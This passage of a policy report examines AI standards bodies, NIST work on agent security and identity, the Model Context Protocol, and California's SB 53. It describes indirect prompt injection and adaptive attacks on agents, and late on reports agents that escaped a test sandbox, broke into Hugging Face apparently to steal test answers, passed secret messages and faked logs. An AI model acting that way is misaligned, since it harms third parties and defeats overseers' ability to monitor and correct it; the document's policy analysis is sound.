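The Commission's review does protect against a standard that falls short of the law, and the Ombudsman, who is outside the dispute, has now examined that review. But the Ombudsman assessed how the Commission behaved, not whether companies had too much influence over the text. A committee could favour industry on every question that the law left open, and its standard might still pass the Commission's review.

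### Possible remedies

The EU already funds some organisations to take part in writing standards. Each year, on average, it gives €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. The total of about €4.2 million has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery. If a specialist costs €120,000 a year, the unions' grant pays for three people.

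The money has paid for real participation. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the unions lead its inclusiveness group, but ECOS seems only to monitor the work on AI. The largest grant goes to business representatives, who may disagree with big technology companies about costs but share their interest in light rules. Reserving more money for work on AI would help groups that speak for the people AI systems assess, such as job applicants, but it would not reveal who the other experts work for.

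Disclosing experts' employers and clients would do that with little difficulty. The Commission objected that its rules for expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that applying them would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest but not against disclosing them, since a Microsoft engineer could name Microsoft as an employer and stay on the committee. Data protection does not seem an insurmountable obstacle either, because CEN and CENELEC could publish the number of experts from each organisation without naming anyone.

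Disclosure is harder to require of consultants, because a client may want its work kept confidential. One rule could let a consultant withhold a client's name only if that client had no stake in the standard. Without a rule like this, a developer that wanted to avoid disclosure could hire a consultant to attend in place of its own staff.

Publishing full minutes would have greater drawbacks, because engineers may speak less freely about weaknesses in their own products and experts could start making speeches for outside readers. CEN and CENELEC also earn money from selling standards, and the Commission says it would have to assess how disclosure would affect their business. A better compromise might be to publish a list of the main proposals when a draft goes to public enquiry, with the type of organisation behind each one and the reason it was accepted or rejected. Readers could then see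 whether industry's proposals were usually accepted, while the engineers' conversations would stay private.

The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when the standards it needs are late or inadequate. These would come from a public authority that voters can hold to account, at least indirectly, and no private body could claim commercial rights over the drafts. But officials would need to know as much as the engineers, and the dozen who reviewed the drafts in 2025 might have struggled to write all of them. Companies would also lobby the officials instead of the committee.

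Common specifications may be more useful as a threat. If companies expected the Commission to publish its own text whenever a standard was late, they would lose their say in the result by drafting slowly. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans at that stage to write common specifications, although it might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Three months later the EU agreed instead to postpone the rules by up to 16 months, so companies kept their say in the standards.

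## International and American standards, from ISO/IEC 42001 to AI agents

The EU's standards for the AI Act are backed by a law, but most other AI standards are not. Companies follow these other standards to reassure customers, win contracts or prepare for later laws. International committees, the American institute NIST and foundations run by industry all write AI standards, and they differ widely in who gets a vote. The main international standard on managing AI took more than four years from the first committee group to publication, while a protocol written by Anthropic spread to most of its large competitors in about a year.

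### How ISO and IEC write a standard

ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI is JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are countries, each represented by its national standards body, such as ANSI for the United States or BSI for Britain. The *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) reported more than 800 experts, 32 published projects and 44 in progress. The plan gives the number of voting countries as 40 in one place and 45 in another, and 25 more countries take part as observers.

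Companies have no vote in SC 42, as on the European committee. An American developer would join the national committee that prepares the US position and try to persuade its other members. The developer's engineers can also draft text in SC 42's working groups if a national body appoints them. Under ISO's rules, experts in working groups act in a personal capacity, although an engineer's employer usually pays for the time and travel.

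| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries vote on whether to start, and several must offer experts |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft |
| Committee | Countries comment until the committee reaches consensus |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote on the draft and send comments |
| Approval | A final vote, which the committee can skip if the enquiry went well |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard and sell copies |

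Consensus in this system means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. It does not require unanimity. At the enquiry stage, two-thirds of the committee's voting members must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If the only votes come from 40 voting members, 27 votes in favour meet the first condition, but the other 13 would break the second. The draft therefore needs 30 votes in favour, and 11 countries can block it.

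ISO usually estimates that a standard takes three years from proposal to publication. ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard on managing AI, took somewhat longer. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October. This was two years before ChatGPT was released. The standard was published in December 2023, 38 months after the plan was approved and 50 months after the advisory group was set up.

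Some groups that speak for the public can follow the work. ISO's page on the committee lists Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation as liaison organisations, along with the European Commission. Liaisons can read and comment on drafts but cannot vote. Everyone else needs an account to see the working documents, so outsiders cannot find out which developer, if any, proposed a particular clause.

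### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work on AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks, and assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must also audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, development records and information for users. The organisation picks the controls it needs to address its risks and explains in writing why it left out any others.

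A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, since ISO does not issue certificates itself. The body's auditors first read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. In 2022 SC 42 began work on rules for certification bodies, which ISO published in 2025 as ISO/IEC 42006. Those rules should help ensure that auditors are competent, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

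Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have obtained certificates for particular services, including Microsoft 365 Copilot. Buyers need to read the scope stated on each certificate, because a certificate for one product does not cover how the company runs the rest of its AI work.

The auditors do not test the model. Suppose a developer's procedure requires a test of whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, followed by a decision from a senior executive. The test shows that the model helps a great deal, and the executive writes down some reasons and releases it anyway. The developer may have followed its procedure perfectly and could keep its certificate, because the standard lets the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. The certificate is still useful, because a developer with audited procedures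 would find it harder to skip the test quietly, and a court or regulator could later read the executive's reasons.

This freedom is the main reason the EU did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's own objectives. A company selling recruitment software could decide that a certain error rate was acceptable, manage the software accordingly and pass its audit, even if the Act required a lower one. The Act also imposes duties that an international standard finished in 2023 could not have covered in detail, such as reporting serious incidents to European authorities. The Commission therefore wanted a separate standard, EN 18286, tied to the text of the law. A company that sells worldwide may now want both, though much of the paperwork should overlap.

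### NIST's framework and the zero drafts

NIST brings experts together and publishes voluntary guidance, but it has no power to regulate AI companies. It also coordinates the federal government's work on AI standards, according to NIST's summary of its AI programme.

NIST's best-known AI document is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which NIST (2026) describes as covering risks to individuals, organisations and society. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a hospital buying a chatbot would decide who is responsible for it (govern), work out where staff would use it and whom it could harm (map), test it (measure), and then fix, restrict or reject it (manage). The framework does not set a passing score for the test, and NIST does not certify anyone.

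Legislators can still give such a document legal force. Texas's AI law, in effect since January 2026, offers a defence to some companies that substantially comply with NIST's version of the framework for generative AI, or with another recognised framework. A company that helped NIST write the guidance may therefore have helped set one of the standards it can meet to qualify for that defence.

NIST is also trying to speed up the work of formal standards bodies. Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people involved in AI standards had told NIST that some standards were needed urgently and that the committees needed a much wider range of experts. These aims conflict because adding participants usually leads to more argument. In March 2025, NIST started a pilot in which it collects views from anyone who wants to contribute, writes as complete a draft as it can, and offers this "zero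 draft" to a standards body as a starting point.

For each topic, NIST publishes a concept paper, then a first draft, then revisions. Contributions become part of the public record, so a reader can compare a company's request with the text that NIST wrote. People outside SC 42 cannot make that comparison with its working papers. However, the standards body that takes on a zero draft can rewrite it, and the public record may end there.

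The first zero draft, on what developers should publish about their models and datasets, appeared in July 2026, 16 months after the pilot began. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gave 16 September as the deadline for comments. If NIST submits a final version in early 2027 and the formal process takes the usual three years, the standard will appear in 2030. A thorough draft could shorten the formal process, but NIST has not yet shown by how much.

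The other zero draft, on testing, has reached the outline stage. It will offer a general framework without specific test methods, although the methods would be more useful to an official who has to judge whether a developer tested its model properly. But NIST wants topics that are "mature enough for standardization", and a fixed test for frontier models could soon be out of date, like the indicators dropped from the European code. NIST has instead asked for comments on draft practices for automated benchmark tests (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). It can revise such guidance without waiting for an international vote.

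### Standards for AI agents

In January 2026 NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked how to secure AI agents. A month later the centre launched a wider programme. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its three strands: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and how agents prove their identity.

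The initiative's stated aims include wide adoption of agents and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Officials with those aims might hesitate to recommend controls that slow agents down. But Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that commenters widely agreed that security worries were already holding back adoption.

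| Subject | Response | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Securing agents | More than 80 substantive comments by March | NIST's summary, May |
| Agent identity and permissions | More than 600 responses to a concept paper | Ten design tenets, October |
| AI incidents | More than 400 people at a workshop in May | Plan for new guidance, November |

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, summarises the comments on security. Amazon, Microsoft and many others wanted NIST to extend its existing guidance to agents instead of creating a new framework. This would suit companies that already follow the guidance and would also spare everyone a second set of rules. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents.

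The Frontier Model Forum and the AI search company Perplexity were among those who argued that a model's own defences are not enough and that at least one control outside the model should apply fixed rules. For example, payment software could refuse any transfer above $500, regardless of the agent's output. This was a candid admission from a forum of leading developers. The recommendation also moves some of the work to the businesses that deploy agents, since they often control the surrounding software.

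Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that the government's definition of a security incident does not cover harm caused by an authorised agent. If an agent uses its own valid password to delete a customer database, nobody has broken in. NIST now plans to revise its main guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the revision may have one part on cyberattacks against AI systems and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part would fill the gap the companies described.

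Their comments may have helped, but the White House had already told NIST in 2025 to work on AI incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) attributes the plan to a workshop with hundreds of participants. Capture is also an unlikely explanation for the result, because a wider definition would lead organisations to record more failures caused by AI developers' products.

### Identity for agents, and who gains from the design

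Agents often use a person's login, so the bank or database can't tell whether a human or a program acted. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles for fixing this. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its permissions should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current technology does not yet fully meet every principle, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

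Several companies that commented on agent security sell identity systems and proposed their own approach as the foundation. Okta wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities", and GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, suggested tying agents' names to domains. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any one company can capture the process now, because the commenters work at many layers of the technology and no layer is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to prevail. They worry more that once NIST picks a design, every other firm would have to build to it, giving the winner a lasting advantage.

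The October principles mostly avoid this problem because they describe what an identity system should do without picking a company's product. NIST next plans demonstrations and a practical guide, where the risk will be greater because a working system has to use somebody's design.

NIST's guidance on agents will be voluntary, but Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use it to judge reasonable care in negligence cases, and they expect government buyers and insurers to write it into their terms. The law firm Pillsbury gave its clients the same forecast as a reason to comment early, before the standards influence procurement and supervision. Large companies have lawyers who read such advice. Only one commenter, the App Association, directly raised the effect on competition, warning that guidance written with giant cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers.

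### Standards from industry bodies

Developers can also write standards without a government or a national delegation. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published a series of technical reports on how its members test for dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds and choose safeguards. By then, Amazon and Meta had joined its four founders. The reports are not formal standards, but they record practices that competing labs can agree on, and a standards body or regulator can borrow from them. Member companies fund and govern the forum, so its reports are unlikely to include a practice that none of them likes.

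The forum also lets its members share information about threats and weaknesses. NIST's slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish this continuing exchange from incident reporting, in which a developer formally notifies a government body. A regulator that relied on the forum would get shared information but no guarantee that developers would formally report incidents.

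The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an industry standard that spread quickly. Anthropic released it in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to tools and data. An application first requests a list of tools from a program called an MCP server. The list describes each tool and the inputs it needs. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, the application sends the request, and the server returns the result for the model to read.

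Connecting 10 applications to 20 tools could take 200 separate connectors without a shared protocol, but only 30 adapters with one, because each application and each tool needs just one adapter. This reduction gave competitors a reason to adopt Anthropic's design. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported it, and developers had built more than 10,000 servers, according to SD Times.

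That month Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The new foundation's eight Platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2025). The Stack reports that Platinum members get seats on the governing board, a say in budgets and new projects, and voting rights. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each also has one representative on the technical committee that reviews proposals for new projects. Five of the eight train their own large models, so AI developers have a majority on that committee.

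The foundation grew to 146 members in February 2026. Its new board chair, David Nalley, works for Amazon Web Services, according to Techzine's *Agentic AI Foundation, the home of MCP, grows to 146 members*. The 18 companies that joined at the middle, Gold level included Huawei and JPMorgan Chase (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). At least one advocacy group also takes part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, says in its *NIST RFI Response* that it belongs to the foundation's working group on governing agents.

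| | SC 42 | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Countries | Member companies, with most power at the Platinum level |
| Example | ISO/IEC 42001 | MCP |
| Speed | 38 months from project plan to publication | 13 months from release to wide use |
| Public interest groups | Some can read and comment on drafts | Some can join working groups |
| Cost of the text | Readers buy it | Free |

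The comparison slightly favors MCP, because one company wrote it before anyone else had to agree. Speed also had a drawback, because the first version had no standard way for a server to check who was connecting to it. Anthropic added one in March 2025, when developers had already built on the protocol. A committee with security specialists from 40 countries might have noticed the omission, but it would probably not have published a standard by then.

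A protocol can settle technical matters that engineers are well placed to decide, such as how a program should list its tools, but it can also settle matters that affect the public, such as whether an agent must identify itself or ask a person before spending money. Governments, trade unions and consumer groups have no vote on those choices at the foundation. Officials also do not have to approve the result, whereas the Commission must approve a European standard before it has legal effect. NIST plans to help remove barriers to open agent protocols and could raise these questions as part of that work, but only as an adviser.

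### What a committee can use from safety research

A commenter on the essay by O'Keefe and colleagues, apparently the standards researcher Peter Cihon, argued that standards are better at spreading good practice than at improving the best practice. In the commenter's view, leading firms develop a practice, and a standard then spreads it to everyone else. If this is right, committees depend on the leading labs to do the research first and publish it in a usable form. Cihon later helped write NIST's summary of the comments on agent security.

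A standards committee needs a quantity with an exact definition, a test that another laboratory can repeat with about the same result, and evidence for where to set the limit. A paper showing that a model sometimes deceives its users may be important but provide little of this. Princeton researchers suggested a possible limit to NIST, arguing that agents in critical infrastructure should succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. Showing 99.9% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure, and 99.999% takes about 300,000. The committee would also have to agree on which tasks count.

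One measure that seems ready is the time it takes to cut off an agent. An operator who sees an agent misbehaving can withdraw its credentials, the digital keys that let it use other systems. The delay runs from that command until the last time any protected system accepts a request from the agent. If the agent sends 20 requests a second, a five-minute delay lets through up to 6,000 more requests, and a two-second delay up to 40.

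In the test, a laboratory has an agent send harmless requests to several systems, withdraws the agent's credentials at a recorded moment and notes when the last request succeeds. If 300 trials all stay within the limit, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of cutoffs would exceed it under the same conditions. The limit can be based on the possible damage. If a bank could reverse 100 mistaken payments and its agent makes 20 a second, the delay must be no more than five seconds. A committee could standardise the test now and let each industry choose its limit.

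This measure also avoids favouring a supplier. A company could pass by issuing credentials that expire every few seconds, or by checking a central list before each request. However, the measure does not undo what the agent has already done, and it would miss an agent that had stolen someone else's credentials. It draws more on ordinary computer security than on research on AI models, which is probably why it is ready.

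Commenters told NIST that indirect prompt injection was the main threat to agents, but resistance to it is much further from being ready. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads the text obeys them. The natural measure is the share of attacks that succeed. If a developer runs 1,000 known attacks and 10 work, the rate is 1%. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at that rate has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

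Real attackers also change their methods when one fails. Comments from the Foundation for American Innovation and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited attacks that adapted to a model's defences and got past them more than 90% of the time. The same model could score 1% or 90%, depending on who attacked it and how long they had. Publishing a list of attacks would make the test easy to repeat, but developers could train their models to resist that list and little else. The test would stay useful for longer if the list were private, though outsiders could not check it.

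No single limit would suit every agent either. A 1% attack success rate might be tolerable for an agent that can only look up the weather and disastrous for one that can empty a bank account. For now, a committee could require developers to report, with any score, how many attempts the attackers made, how much they knew about the defences, and what the agent had permission to do. It could also require a fixed control outside the model, as many of the commenters proposed.

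Monitoring AI systems after release is at a similar stage. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a review of the research to compile a report on the gaps, barriers and open questions in the field. Researchers can use the open questions to choose what to measure next, but a standards committee cannot turn them into requirements.

Developers could speed up work on a standard for prompt injection by sharing records of the attacks they see. They have far more of these records than anyone else because people attack their products every day. But a developer that chose the attacks for the standard's test could leave out the ones that succeed against its own model. Several competing developers should therefore contribute attacks, and testers who work for none of them should choose the final set and add attacks of their own.

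## From company safety policies to California law

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. Two years later, California required large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them, so a company practice became law without going through a standards committee. The companies still decide what to promise in their frameworks. The law's limits became clear in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

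### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to test each new generation of models for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company promised to add stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

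That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of this kind. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Each company would choose its own thresholds, and no government could punish a company for breaking these promises.

Anthropic's leaders spent months drafting an early safety framework, yet found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. Legislators could not easily have learned this from anyone else. The experience also supported Anthropic's argument that the state should not dictate what such frameworks contained.

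### SB 1047 and the companies' letters

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed making safety policies compulsory. His bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), before training a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity and a way to shut the model down. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

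In a letter to the legislature that July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. It objected mainly to letting the state sue companies over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. It argued that AI safety was too new for settled best practices and that officials had never built a frontier model. It proposed that companies write and publish their own safety protocols, and that the state punish only dishonesty, failure to publish or follow a protocol, and imminent catastrophic risks. A developer whose poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it, even if someone else had misused the model.

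Legislators adopted many of these changes in August. They dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). In a second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said the new text was about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. The company thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but was not certain.

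OpenAI opposed the bill even after the amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate such risks and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom about the bill, calling the risks it addressed hypothetical.

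Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. But the law he signed a year later has the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so his stated objection does not explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. The second bill's much lighter duties are a more likely explanation.

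### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and others could check the companies' claims. The report compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer.

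Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares SB 53 with SB 1047 and with the voluntary frameworks that came before both bills.

| | Voluntary framework | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that choose to have one | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
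| What the company publishes | What it chooses | Redacted safety protocol and records | Framework, plus a report on each new model |
| Incident reports to the state | None | Within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Whistleblower protection | Company policy and general law | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks |
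| Outside audit | Optional | Compulsory | Optional |
| Ability to shut a model down | Optional | Compulsory | Optional |
| Maximum penalty | None | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

Much of what SB 53 requires was already company practice. A finding in the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice. According to the California State Senate, Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. Developers can meet the requirement to report on each new model by publishing a system card, a document on the model's capabilities and tests that leading companies already published at release.

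The main change is that a framework now has legal force. A large developer must describe, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. The attorney general can seek a fine if the company breaks its own framework or misleads the public about following it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

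The state does not set a minimum for what a framework must achieve. A company could describe a weak test and a high threshold, follow both and still comply with the law. It can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all already weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

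Enforcing a company's own promises may encourage it to promise less. A firm that promises to run 12 named tests before every launch breaks the law if it runs 11, but it would be hard to show that a firm had broken a promise to "test appropriately". Europe's code of practice also builds on company frameworks, but it names four risks that every signatory must assess and gives officials the full results, while California receives only summaries.

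### What legislators removed from SB 53

Legislators weakened the bill in the few weeks before it passed. The committee's analysis lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

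The new maximum fine, $1 million, is trivial for a large developer. It equals 0.01% of $10 billion in revenue. Under SB 1047, a company that had spent $100 million on computing to train a model could have owed $10 million for a first offence.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised the late changes to who counts as a whistleblower. The new protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would not qualify. They could still rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer has not broken any law. Contractors, who do a lot of the testing and data work at AI companies, have even less protection.

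Much of the opposition came from industry groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Chamber of Progress complained that the bill would make developers spend significant time and resources on hypothetical risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Anthropic supported the bill, as did unions, civil society groups and the three advocacy organisations that sponsored it.

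Even so, SB 53 resembles what Anthropic had wanted the year before.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | Amended SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Yes, though another agency got some of its powers | Yes |
| Companies decide what their protocols contain | Mostly | Yes |
| 15 days to report an incident | No | Yes |
| No contractors in the whistleblower rules | No | Yes |
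| No duty on cloud companies to check customers | No | Yes |
| Liability after a catastrophe if the protocol was poor | Yes | No |

The match does not prove that Anthropic caused each change. Other companies disliked the same provisions, and the expert report gave its own reasons for favoring disclosure. Still, Anthropic got nearly everything it had asked for, but not the part that would have cost a careless developer the most.

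Anthropic had itself warned against such a result in its August 2024 letter. It wrote that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval, and it called for harder incentives as well, such as liability, insurance or private regulators. SB 53 is slightly tougher than the kind of law Anthropic warned about, because a company can be fined for breaking its framework, though not for having a bad one. Anthropic still endorsed the bill, and in its statement praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. A company can reasonably support a weak law when the alternative is none, and Newsom had just shown that he would veto a stronger one.

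### The first year of the law

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages, escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own models. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

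At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The attack was none of the four kinds of critical safety incident that SB 53 covers. Two of them, theft of model weights and loss of control, count only if someone is hurt or killed. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

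The fourth kind is less clear-cut. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer. The state could still have decided that the episode did not show a great enough risk of catastrophe, but the law is open to interpretation, and a company deciding whether to report has an incentive to read the requirement narrowly.

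Outsiders cannot tell how many reports companies have filed. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027 at the earliest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. There appear to be no publicly known fines under SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted that the state would have no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

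Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that campaigns for such laws, thinks the bill's audits and other requirements might have helped prevent it. Both have an interest in saying so, and an annual audit could easily have missed an unknown flaw in one internal service. Still, SB 1047 would have given outsiders a right to examine OpenAI's precautions. Instead, the public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators it had chosen to admit. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation and sued OpenAI in November over attacks by its agents.

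### New York's version and California's proposed repairs

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. It remains stricter than SB 53 in some respects: developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no record yet of how it works.

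Illinois has a similar law, and legislators in other states have introduced bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A practice that Anthropic started in 2023 has thus become the usual starting point for American legislation. Laws modeled on California's will repeat any weaknesses in its text as well as its strengths.

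California may now restore much of what it dropped. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations, some of which revived ideas from the bill he had vetoed, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. A panel of four experts helped draw them up. They appeared on 18 November, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the main ones:

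- compulsory testing by licensed independent auditors, whom the state might assign
- 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days
- whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees
- power for the state to order an emergency shutdown

The state would also set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to the companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). This would close the largest gap in SB 53. None of the four panel members works for an AI developer, although one was an early product leader at Google. The proposals need new legislation, and Xavier Becerra, who won the November election for governor, will soon succeed Newsom.

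Several people who worked on California's approach have since changed jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out laws like SB 53, discloses that Cuéllar is now at Anthropic and that Dean Ball, one of the guide's advisers, is at OpenAI. Another contributor has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. Cuéllar's move shows how few people know this subject well and how many of them developers can hire. It does not mean that he favoured developers when he helped lead the expert report, which called for more independent checking than legislators enacted.

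### Lobbying and campaign money

Developers can also pay to lobby lawmakers. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, the year California considered SB 1047, and Anthropic reported $720,000. These figures do not include lobbying in Sacramento.

Campaign groups raise much larger sums. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It opposes what it regards as a patchwork of state AI laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

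Wiener also ran for Congress in 2026, and Mission Local reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had given him hundreds of thousands of dollars in support. The donations make it harder to treat either company as having a single political interest, since its staff may not share its leaders' politics. They also mean that the author of California's AI safety laws has benefited from money earned at the companies those laws regulate.

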